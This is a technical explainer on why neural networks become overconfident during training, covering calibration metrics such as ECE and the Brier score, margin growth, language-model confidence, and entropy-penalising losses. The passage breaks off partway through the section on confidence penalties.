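# Why neural networks grow overconfident in training, and how entropy floors and other methods preserve their uncertainty

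## What is calibration, and how does it differ from low entropy?

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence in its answers and the share of those answers that are right. In the usual example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Weather forecasters were working on calibration by 1950, but it drew wide attention in neural network research only after the 2017 paper reported that modern image classifiers were markedly overconfident.

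Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and it is low when nearly all the probability is on one of them. We can compute a prediction's entropy from the model's output alone, but measuring calibration also requires knowing the right answers. The two are easy to confuse because training tends to lower entropy and often damages calibration at the same time.

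### From logits to probabilities

A classifier is a network that sorts an input, such as a photograph, into one of K classes. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by their sum makes the results add up to 1. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67.

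Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the logits changes them. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0, for example, raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the answer. A network can therefore become more confident without getting more answers right.

A language model applies the same function at each step. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates text by choosing a token, appending it to the text, and computing a new distribution for the next one.

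The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K outcomes are equally likely. The three-class example has an entropy of 0.83 nats out of a possible 1.10, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.44.

### Scoring a probability

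A scoring rule evaluates predicted probabilities against the correct answer. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy loss, is the average over examples of −log of the probability given to the correct class. An example's loss is 0.40 if that probability is 0.67 and 2.41 if it is 0.09, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that this is a drawback, because one mislabelled example can greatly raise the average. By contrast, the Brier score adds up the squared differences (pₖ − yₖ)² over the classes, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so no example can contribute more than 2. For a yes-or-no event, it is common to use just (p − y)².

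Both are proper scoring rules. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use, a rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. A short calculation shows why the Brier score qualifies. Suppose an event has true probability q and the forecast is p. The expected score is

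q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so an honest forecast minimizes the expected squared error. Absolute error, |p − y|, lacks this property and can reward exaggeration. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.30.

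*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits NLL in a similar way. Expected NLL is the entropy of the true distribution q plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), which measures how far the forecast p is from q. The lowest expected NLL any forecaster can reach is therefore the entropy of q.

### Measuring calibration

Perfect calibration means that, for every value p between 0 and 1,

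P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Researchers can't check this directly with a finite test set, because two predictions seldom have exactly the same confidence. Instead, they sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a handful of them.

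Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin by its size and reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total, and acc(m) and conf(m) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.95, of which 48 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.60, of which 22 are right. The accuracies are 0.80 and 0.55, the gaps 0.15 and 0.05, and

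ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports both ECE and positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Both bins in the example are overconfident, so PCE is also 0.11. If 26 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, their accuracy would be 0.65, above their confidence. ECE would still be 0.11, but PCE would drop to 0.09.

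These measures assess only the class with the highest predicted probability. Lane describes a stricter standard that requires the probabilities of all the classes to be jointly calibrated. This matters when an unlikely outcome would be harmful, such as a rare but dangerous disease.

### What ECE leaves out

ECE depends on the choice of bins. In the variant with 26 right answers, a single bin for all 100 predictions would have average confidence 0.81 and accuracy 0.74, for an ECE of 0.07 instead of 0.11, because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example in which the errors cancel completely, so ECE is zero although the individual probabilities are off by 0.15. Narrower bins can inflate ECE instead. When a bin contains few predictions, its accuracy differs from its average confidence by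 chance, and taking the absolute value counts that noise as error. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the distortion varies with a model's accuracy, which makes it harder to compare models of different accuracy. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) also describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to implementation.

A low ECE also doesn't show whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that more refined forecasts would be more useful for decisions. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model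 that is right 70% of the time and always gives confidence 0.70 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that reducing calibration error alone can make a classifier less accurate. The paper expresses the Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination (how well the probabilities tell the classes apart) plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the data. Resin measured these terms for seven image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, before and after applying a published correction to their probabilities. In units of one hundredth, average miscalibration fell from 0.039 to 0.003, but discrimination fell from 0.702 to 0.128 and the Brier score worsened from 0.327 to 0.865. Accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%.

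Ma and colleagues add that ECE can fall during training merely because accuracy rises. If a model gives every answer with confidence 0.95 and its accuracy improves from 60% to 75%, ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.20, even though the model still has confidence 0.95 in every wrong answer. PCE, which separates overconfidence from underconfidence, falls by the same amount, so it also depends on accuracy.

### Low entropy with and without calibration

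A model that answers yes-or-no questions with confidence 0.98 has an entropy of 0.10 nats per answer. If it is right 98% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, and more entropy would make its probabilities worse. If it is right 80% of the time, its entropy is the same, but its confidence is 18 percentage points too high. A model can also be underconfident, spreading its probability more widely than its accuracy justifies.

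| Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 98% | calibrated |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 80% | overconfident |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 55% | calibrated |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 90% | underconfident |

Overconfidence raises the second model's average NLL to 0.80. If the model had given the same answers with confidence 0.80, its average NLL would have been 0.50.

Among calibrated forecasts, the one with lower entropy is usually more useful. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes the principle that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as they can while keeping them calibrated. We would hope to see entropy fall during training as the model learns, but the fall becomes a fault when accuracy does not improve enough to match the model's added confidence.

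### Reading confidence from a language model

A classifier has one obvious confidence. For a language model there are several, and they can give different numbers for the same answer.

Token probability comes directly from softmax. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the available letters add up to 1. For a longer answer, Ma and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, while other researchers average them. The results can differ greatly. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.60 and the average is 0.95.

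To measure agreement among samples, we ask the model the same question several times. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. Agreement is harder to count in free text, because "Paris" and "It is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, one of the methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), groups samples that have the same meaning and computes entropy over the groups. If a model gives the same answer in many different wordings, its entropy over wordings is high but its semantic entropy is zero.

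Stated confidence is a number, such as "73%", that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. Because the number is generated text, it need not match the model's underlying probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the worst failures occurred when the model stated high confidence even though its accuracy was low and its first-token probabilities were widely spread.

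Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared these readings on 23 open model variants, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples. Stated numbers were the worst calibrated and tended to be multiples of five. In a smaller test without answer options, token probability had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for verbal hedges such as "probably" converted into probabilities. Terranova and colleagues' explanation is that in free text, token probability reflects the fluency of the wording more than the likelihood that the answer is correct. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability on exam questions in African languages, but about equal values for the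 two in English.

Such rankings can depend on the prompt used to measure token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four question sets, the answers' average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. The answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In eight of the 20, changing the prompt reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Switching to a different ECE estimator changed the gap between the two by at most 0.027, so in this setting the bins mattered far less than the prompt. A claim that a language model is overconfident therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of confidence and how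 the researchers obtained it.

### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Uncertainty is called aleatoric when the input does not fully determine the answer, as with a blurred photograph or the next toss of a coin. Further training on the same kind of data will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reviews attempts to make the distinction precise.

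A common formula, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) examines critically, applies to a collection of plausible models, for instance several networks trained separately on the same data:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

If two networks answering a yes-or-no question both give each answer a probability of 0.5, their total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, and all of it counts as data uncertainty. If one network is certain of yes and the other is certain of no, their average prediction and total uncertainty are the same, but the formula treats all of it as model uncertainty because it comes from their disagreement. A single softmax output of 0.5 is not enough to distinguish these cases.

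The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone measures the coin's full physical state. Similarly, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model may resolve what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. The estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments in which measures of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they were close to measuring the same thing.

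Even a rough distinction between randomness in the outcome and gaps in the model's knowledge helps in judging whether entropy should fall. A model that predicts fair coin tosses should stay at 0.69 nats however long it trains, because training can't make the tosses more predictable. On a question with a definite answer, entropy should fall as the model learns the answer.

### Two kinds of training

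Fitting labelled data means giving a network inputs paired with correct answers and adjusting its parameters in many small steps to lower the NLL of those answers. Image classifiers usually learn this way. So do language models in their first stage of training, where the correct answer is the next token of an existing text.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of answers to copy. The model, called the policy, generates its own responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check marks each response right or wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. A reward for correctness alone is the same whether the model gave a right response a probability of 0.3 or 0.99, so unlike NLL,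 it does not score the model's probabilities.

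## Why does a classifier grow more confident once it fits its training data?

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize negative log-likelihood (NLL), which reaches zero only if the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1. Softmax can't produce that probability from finite logits, so even after a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the NLL by enlarging the logits. This also makes the network more confident about new examples, including those it gets wrong. Researchers have observed this in many image classifiers, but the effect is weaker in some newer designs and mostly absent in language models trained only to predict text.

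### Margins keep growing

With two classes, the margin m is the correct class's logit minus the other logit. The probability of the correct class and the loss on that example depend only on m:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

NLL = log(1 + exp(−m))

The answer is right whenever the margin m is positive, so raising m from 2 to 4 doesn't change the answer, but it lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of NLL with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, so the upward push on that logit weakens as p approaches 1 but never stops.

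Now take a test set on which the network is right 90% of the time, and suppose that its margin is +m on every right answer and −m on every wrong one. The average test NLL is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.1m

The logarithm is also the loss on a fitted training set with margin m, and it shrinks towards zero as m grows. The extra 0.1m comes from the wrong answers and grows without limit.

| Margin | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Training NLL | Test NLL | Test accuracy |
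|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.313 | 0.41 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.127 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.42 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | 90% |

Doubling the margins from 2 to 4 raises confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 and test NLL from 0.33 to 0.42, but cuts the training loss to a seventh. Test NLL is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where confidence is 0.90 and matches test accuracy. Training loss keeps falling as the margins grow past that point.

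The same rise in confidence improves calibration on the training set and worsens it on the test set. The network classifies every training example correctly, so a confidence of 0.88 on that set is 12 percentage points too low, and 0.98 is only 2 points too low. On the test set, confidence goes from 2 points too low to 8 points too high.

### Why the growth has no natural end

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that margins grow forever in a simple case. They considered a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, on linearly separable data, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. Adding a small multiple of those weights to the current ones raises every margin and lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Gradient descent with small enough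 steps still drives the loss to zero, which requires the weights to grow without bound.

They also worked out how fast this happens. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the direction that separates the two classes by the widest gap, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The smallest margins grow like log t, and the loss falls like 1/t. Each additional unit of margin therefore multiplies the total number of steps required by about 2.7, so confidence rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

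In a linear classifier, the direction of the weights determines the answers, and their size determines the confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly increasing the size while the direction slowly rotates towards the one that separates the classes by the widest gap. For almost all datasets, the distance from that final direction shrinks only like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so the answers can still improve when the training loss is already tiny. Soudry and colleagues point out that this can make further training worthwhile even if the loss on held-out data is rising. Engineers who care mainly about accuracy therefore have a reason to keep training after the probabilities have started to get worse.

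The theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks. Soudry and colleagues extend it to more than two classes and, under restrictive conditions, to training a single layer of a deep network. Other optimisers can make the weights converge to a different direction. The theorem also applies only to training without a penalty on large weights. Weight decay, a common technique, adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. As the weights grow, this penalty rises while the benefit of larger margins shrinks exponentially, so the combined objective is lowest at finite weights.

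### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

In 2005, neural networks were still considered well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues showed that this had changed by comparing two image classifiers on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

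To find out what had changed, they varied one feature of a network at a time. ECE rose substantially when they added layers to a ResNet, and also when they widened a 14-layer one. Even the smallest networks in these tests were somewhat miscalibrated. They explain that a larger network can keep lowering the training NLL by becoming more confident after it has classified nearly all the training examples correctly.

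Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training more stable, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. This happened at both low and high learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Guo and colleagues couldn't say exactly why.

Weight decay had the opposite effect. In the 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as the penalty grew stronger, well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. This fits the theory, since stronger decay leaves the weights less room to grow. Yet the top models of 2015 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones. Guo and colleagues were careful not to claim that any of these features causes miscalibration.

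They also tracked test error and test NLL while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Both dropped sharply when they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test NLL then began to rise, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities got worse even as it made fewer mistakes on new data, which is called NLL overfitting. In the usual kind of overfitting, a model fits its training data so closely that it makes more mistakes on new data.

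Test NLL can rise while the error rate falls, because each remaining mistake adds more loss. In the two-class example, suppose the error rate falls from 29% to 27% while the margins grow from 2 to 4. The loss on each wrong answer rises from 2.13 to 4.02, so the test NLL rises from 0.71 to 1.10.

### The part played by wrong answers

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, checked which test examples cause the rise. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, and separately tracked the test examples it got right and wrong. Average test NLL and ECE both started to climb after epoch 150, when the learning rate fell to a tenth of its earlier value. The whole increase in NLL came from the misclassified examples, while the NLL of correctly classified ones kept falling.

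Entropy fell throughout training on both right and wrong answers. Lower entropy on the right answers would have been welcome, but the network was also concentrating its probability on wrong classes. Its confidence was therefore rising in general, largely regardless of whether its answers were right.

The size of the network's weights also suggests that growing logits worsen its calibration. Mukhoti and colleagues compared this network, trained on cross-entropy, with others trained on focal loss, which puts less weight on examples the network already classifies confidently. The last layer's weights were at first smaller in the cross-entropy network, but between epochs 150 and 250, as its calibration deteriorated, they grew larger than those in the focal-loss networks. This is only a correlation from one architecture and one dataset.

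Stopping training early can improve calibration, but it can also leave the classifier less accurate. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the point in the cross-entropy run with the lowest ECE on held-out data. Test ECE improved, but test error was significantly higher than at the end of training. No single stopping point gave both the best accuracy and the best calibration, so anyone who trains a classifier this way has to choose between them or find another way to limit confidence.

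### Calibration and the curvature of the loss

The experiments above connect calibration to the size of the weights. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the curvature of the loss. The training loss forms a surface when plotted against a network's parameters, and its curvature at the current parameters is how quickly the slope changes as they move. The paper measures sharpness, the curvature in the most strongly curved direction, using a standard approximation called the Gauss–Newton matrix.

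This is expensive to compute, so they used a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units and trained it on CIFAR-10. They tried five optimisers, each at four learning rates:

- gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step
- stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch
- AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter
- Muon, a newer method that evens out an update's strength across directions
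- sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters where small changes hardly raise the loss

Training ECE and sharpness both started low, rose together as the curvature approached the largest value at which the step size still allows stable progress, and fell later in training. Their correlation, averaged over learning rates, was high on the training data for most optimisers, but on test data it ranged from almost perfect to slightly negative.

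| Optimiser | Correlation of sharpness with training ECE | Correlation of sharpness with test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Morosini and colleagues explain the link with a bound that depends on the margins. For a right answer, the gap between correctness (counted as 1) and confidence is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. For a wrong answer, correctness is 0 and the gap is the confidence itself. That can't exceed 1 − p either, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. With K classes, each of the K − 1 incorrect classes has a logit at least m below the correct one, so softmax gives

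1 − p ≤ (K − 1) exp(−m)

ECE is never larger than the average of these individual gaps. If Q is the average of exp(−m) over the examples, then

ECE ≤ (K − 1) Q

sharpness ≤ 2C² (K − 1) Q

The constant C limits how much a given change in the parameters can change the logits. When the network classifies every training example correctly, training ECE is also at least Q/K. In that case, as the margins grow, Q shrinks towards zero on the training set, and ECE and sharpness shrink with it.

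The bound is much less informative about test data. A wrong answer has a margin of zero or less, so it adds at least 1 to the sum that Q averages. With ten classes and 20% errors, the upper limit on ECE is at least 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, which rules nothing out because ECE can never exceed 1. A few confidently wrong answers can also dominate Q, and nothing in training pushes their margins up.

This split is clearest with Muon, whose training ECE fell almost to zero while its test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues attribute both to unusually large margins on the training examples, which left the network severely overconfident on test examples near the boundary between classes. In a further experiment, they trained a 20-layer ResNet with cross-entropy and evaluated it at its best point on held-out data. Muon's test ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.081 for SGD, 0.061 for AdamW and 0.020 for SAM.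 So Muon is not always the worst calibrated on new data, but a network with a low training ECE can still have a high test ECE.

The comparison of optimisers suggests that high curvature does not directly cause miscalibration. SAM kept sharpness below that of ordinary gradient descent, yet its training ECE peaked at a similar level. Muon and a method that removes the most strongly curved directions from each update had much lower peaks, even though their sharpness changed in quite different ways during training. In a linear classifier on separable data, the curvature goes to zero as confidence goes to 1, so a flat loss surface can accompany extreme overconfidence.

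The evidence comes entirely from small image classifiers. Morosini and colleagues don't claim that their bounds are tight or that a single constant C holds throughout a deep network, and they leave language models to future work. They also used the bound to design CalMO, a training loss whose results are best discussed with those of other losses that limit confidence.

### Newer image classifiers

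*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families in 2021 and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than older networks. Models had grown since 2017, so this is evidence that larger networks are not always more overconfident. The best families were the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters used throughout LeNet and ResNet. BiT, a family of ResNets trained on a large image collection before ImageNet, also did well.

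Within most families, larger models still had higher calibration error and made fewer classification errors. But size couldn't explain the differences between families, because at any given accuracy a Vision Transformer was better calibrated than a BiT model. On images unlike the training data, such as blurred or pixelated photographs, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones.

The amount of data in the first stage of training didn't explain the differences either. After temperature scaling, a correction that divides a finished model's logits by one number, one BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 when that stage used 1.3 million images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Longer training in that stage, however, made models more accurate but worse calibrated, as we would expect from the growth of margins.

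The researchers suspect that architecture accounts for much of the rest, but they didn't isolate which part of it is responsible. Margin growth pushes a trained network toward overconfidence, and how overconfident it becomes evidently depends on its design and training schedule. The 2017 result is best read as describing the networks and training practices of that time.

### Why base language models are usually calibrated

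A base language model has been through only the first stage of training, next-token prediction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that these models mostly aren't badly overconfident, even though they minimise the same loss as image classifiers and are usually far larger.

The study measured a model's confidence by how much its 50 responses to each question agreed, counting responses with the same meaning as the same answer. It included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. When base models answered directly, in a phrase or a full sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, and calibration was not clearly related to accuracy.

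This explanation builds on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). Training on a proper loss such as NLL doesn't guarantee that a real network is calibrated, because training rarely finds the best possible model. The paper shows that a weaker condition than finding that model is enough for calibration.

Suppose that a model is right on only 60% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.7. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 for these answers would lower the loss without making the model more accurate. The expected squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.24, and the expected NLL from 0.696 to 0.673. Correcting any other miscalibration would lower the loss in the same way, so if no such replacement can lower it, the model must already be calibrated.

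Błasiok and colleagues call the largest possible saving the post-processing gap. For squared error it is

gap = E[(y − f)²] − min over η of E[(y − f − η(f))²]

Here f is the model's probability for a yes-or-no outcome y, and η(f) is a correction that depends only on f and can't change faster than f does. They proved that this gap bounds a smoothed version of calibration error from both sides, so one is small exactly when the other is. A similar result holds for NLL, with the correction applied to the logits. A model can have a small gap without being accurate. For example, a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain has no gap, because no adjustment to that one number would lower the expected loss.

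The expectations in the formula are over new data, so a network with a tiny training loss can still be far from optimal in Błasiok and colleagues' sense. If overconfidence has raised its test NLL, shrinking its logits would lower that NLL again. In the two-class example, reducing the margins from 4 to 2.2 would cut test NLL from 0.42 to 0.33.

Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why language models differ from image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often continue as the loss gets worse. The CIFAR-100 run, for example, continued past its lowest NLL and gained two percentage points of accuracy. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it in their discussion and didn't test it by training the same model both ways.

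Text also differs from typical classification data because the same few words can continue in many ways. A model can therefore give every observed next token a probability near 1 only if it memorises the surrounding text. Soudry and colleagues' proof applies only to a model that gets every training example right. A language model that sees most of its training text only a few times is usually far from doing so, and its loss has a minimum at finite logits.

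Calibrated next-token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower its loss on whole responses. They also argue, but only partly prove, that training removes any miscalibration a model could easily correct. To correct its confidence in "Paris", a model has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, so it must be able to predict which answer it will give before it writes anything.

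This implies that calibration should be worse when a model reasons step by step, because its final answer is then hard to predict from the question alone. The researchers found this on mathematics problems, where base models became underconfident. On one set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the alternatives. In another test, the researchers trained small add-on modules for base models of five sizes to predict the distribution of final answers directly from the question. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

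### Does generated text have too little entropy?

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) took short openings from the training data of three families of open models and compared the original continuations with ones the models generated. The generated text varied less, even when each token was drawn at random from the model's unaltered probabilities, and this result seems at odds with good calibration.

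Their measure is conditional entropy, the variety that remains in the continuations once we know the openings. They couldn't compute it separately for each opening, because most openings have only one original continuation. Instead, they used an embedding model to turn texts into vectors, so that similar texts lie close together, and calculated entropy from the similarities between pairs of examples:

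H(continuation | opening) = H(K_both / n) − H(K_opening / n)

K_opening is a table of the similarities between n openings. K_both multiplies each entry by the similarity between the two corresponding continuations. The entropy of such a table is −Σ λ log λ, where the λ are its eigenvalues divided by n. Wu and Farnia report the exponential of the result, which we can think of as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

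| Model family | Training text | Generated from unaltered probabilities | Most probable token at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 179.4 |

Always choosing the most probable token removes much more variety than random sampling does, but some is missing in every case. Random sampling removes 12% for OLMo and about 8% for the other two. The loss also appeared in models of up to 7 billion parameters and in continuations of up to 64 tokens, though it was smaller with longer openings.

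If a model has less ordinary entropy than its data, that is evidence of miscalibration. When all of a model's probabilities are calibrated, its average entropy equals its expected NLL, which can't be lower than the entropy of the data. This argument doesn't apply directly to Wu and Farnia's measure, because that measure depends on which differences the embedding model captures.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested only the confidence in the most common answer. Suppose the true distribution gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and four others 0.1 each, while the model gives the same answer 0.6 and just one of the others 0.4. The model's confidence in the top answer is perfectly calibrated, but its distribution has an entropy of 0.67 nats, compared with 1.23 for the true distribution. A model can therefore pass their test and still leave out much of the variety in the data, so the two findings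 are compatible.

A more serious disagreement is with *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), which found that base models generate text with too much entropy. A calibrated model's average entropy per token as it writes should equal its NLL on human text. In texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the entropy was higher, and the difference grew with length. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already found this upward drift in GPT-2 and an older kind of network. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate, because after generating an unlikely token, a model has to continue from text unlike anything it was trained on, which makes its predictions less certain.

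Both recent studies include the Pythia models, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation. The studies also differ in the length of the text they tested (Wu and Farnia's main test used continuations of only two to four tokens) and in how they measured entropy. Token entropy rises with any uncertainty about the next token, including when the options are trivial changes of wording or the text is drifting into incoherence, while similarity-based entropy rises only if the embedding model represents the resulting texts differently. A model could therefore score too high on one measure and too low on the other. Neither study computes both measures on the same samples, so this explanation is untested. Wu and Farnia's result suggests that some variety is missing before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish that base models are overconfident.

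## Which training losses keep a classifier from becoming too sure?

Even after a classifier fits its training data, larger margins keep lowering its cross-entropy loss. Several other losses weaken or remove this effect by penalising low entropy, softening the labels, giving less weight to confident predictions or penalising miscalibration directly. Most of them lower expected calibration error (ECE) on new data that resembles the training data. Researchers disagree about whether they still help after a simple correction to the trained model. With that correction, label smoothing usually does worse than cross-entropy, while focal loss sometimes does better.

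### The distribution that minimises each loss

The table compares losses by the predicted probabilities at which each is lowest, in two situations. In the first, there are ten classes and an input always has the same label, as when a network memorises a photograph. In the second, there are two classes and inputs of a given kind have the more common label 90% of the time.

| Loss | Confidence, fixed label | Entropy (nats), fixed label | Confidence, 90% label |
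|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 0.48 | 1.84 | 0.71 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |

Cross-entropy is the only proper scoring rule of these losses, so only it gives the correct value of 0.90 in the last column. The other losses would make an ideal classifier underconfident there. They can still improve a real network, because their bias towards underconfidence partly offsets the network's overconfidence on new data.

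### Penalising low entropy

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted a multiple of the entropy from the usual loss:

loss = −log p_y − β H(p)

Here p_y is the probability of the labelled class and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed label, the minimiser divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes, and setting the derivative to zero gives

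β × p_y × margin = 1

The loss is therefore lowest at a finite margin for any positive β. With ten classes and β = 0.1, that margin is about 10, which still gives a confidence of 0.9996. With β = 1, the confidence at the lowest loss is only 0.48.

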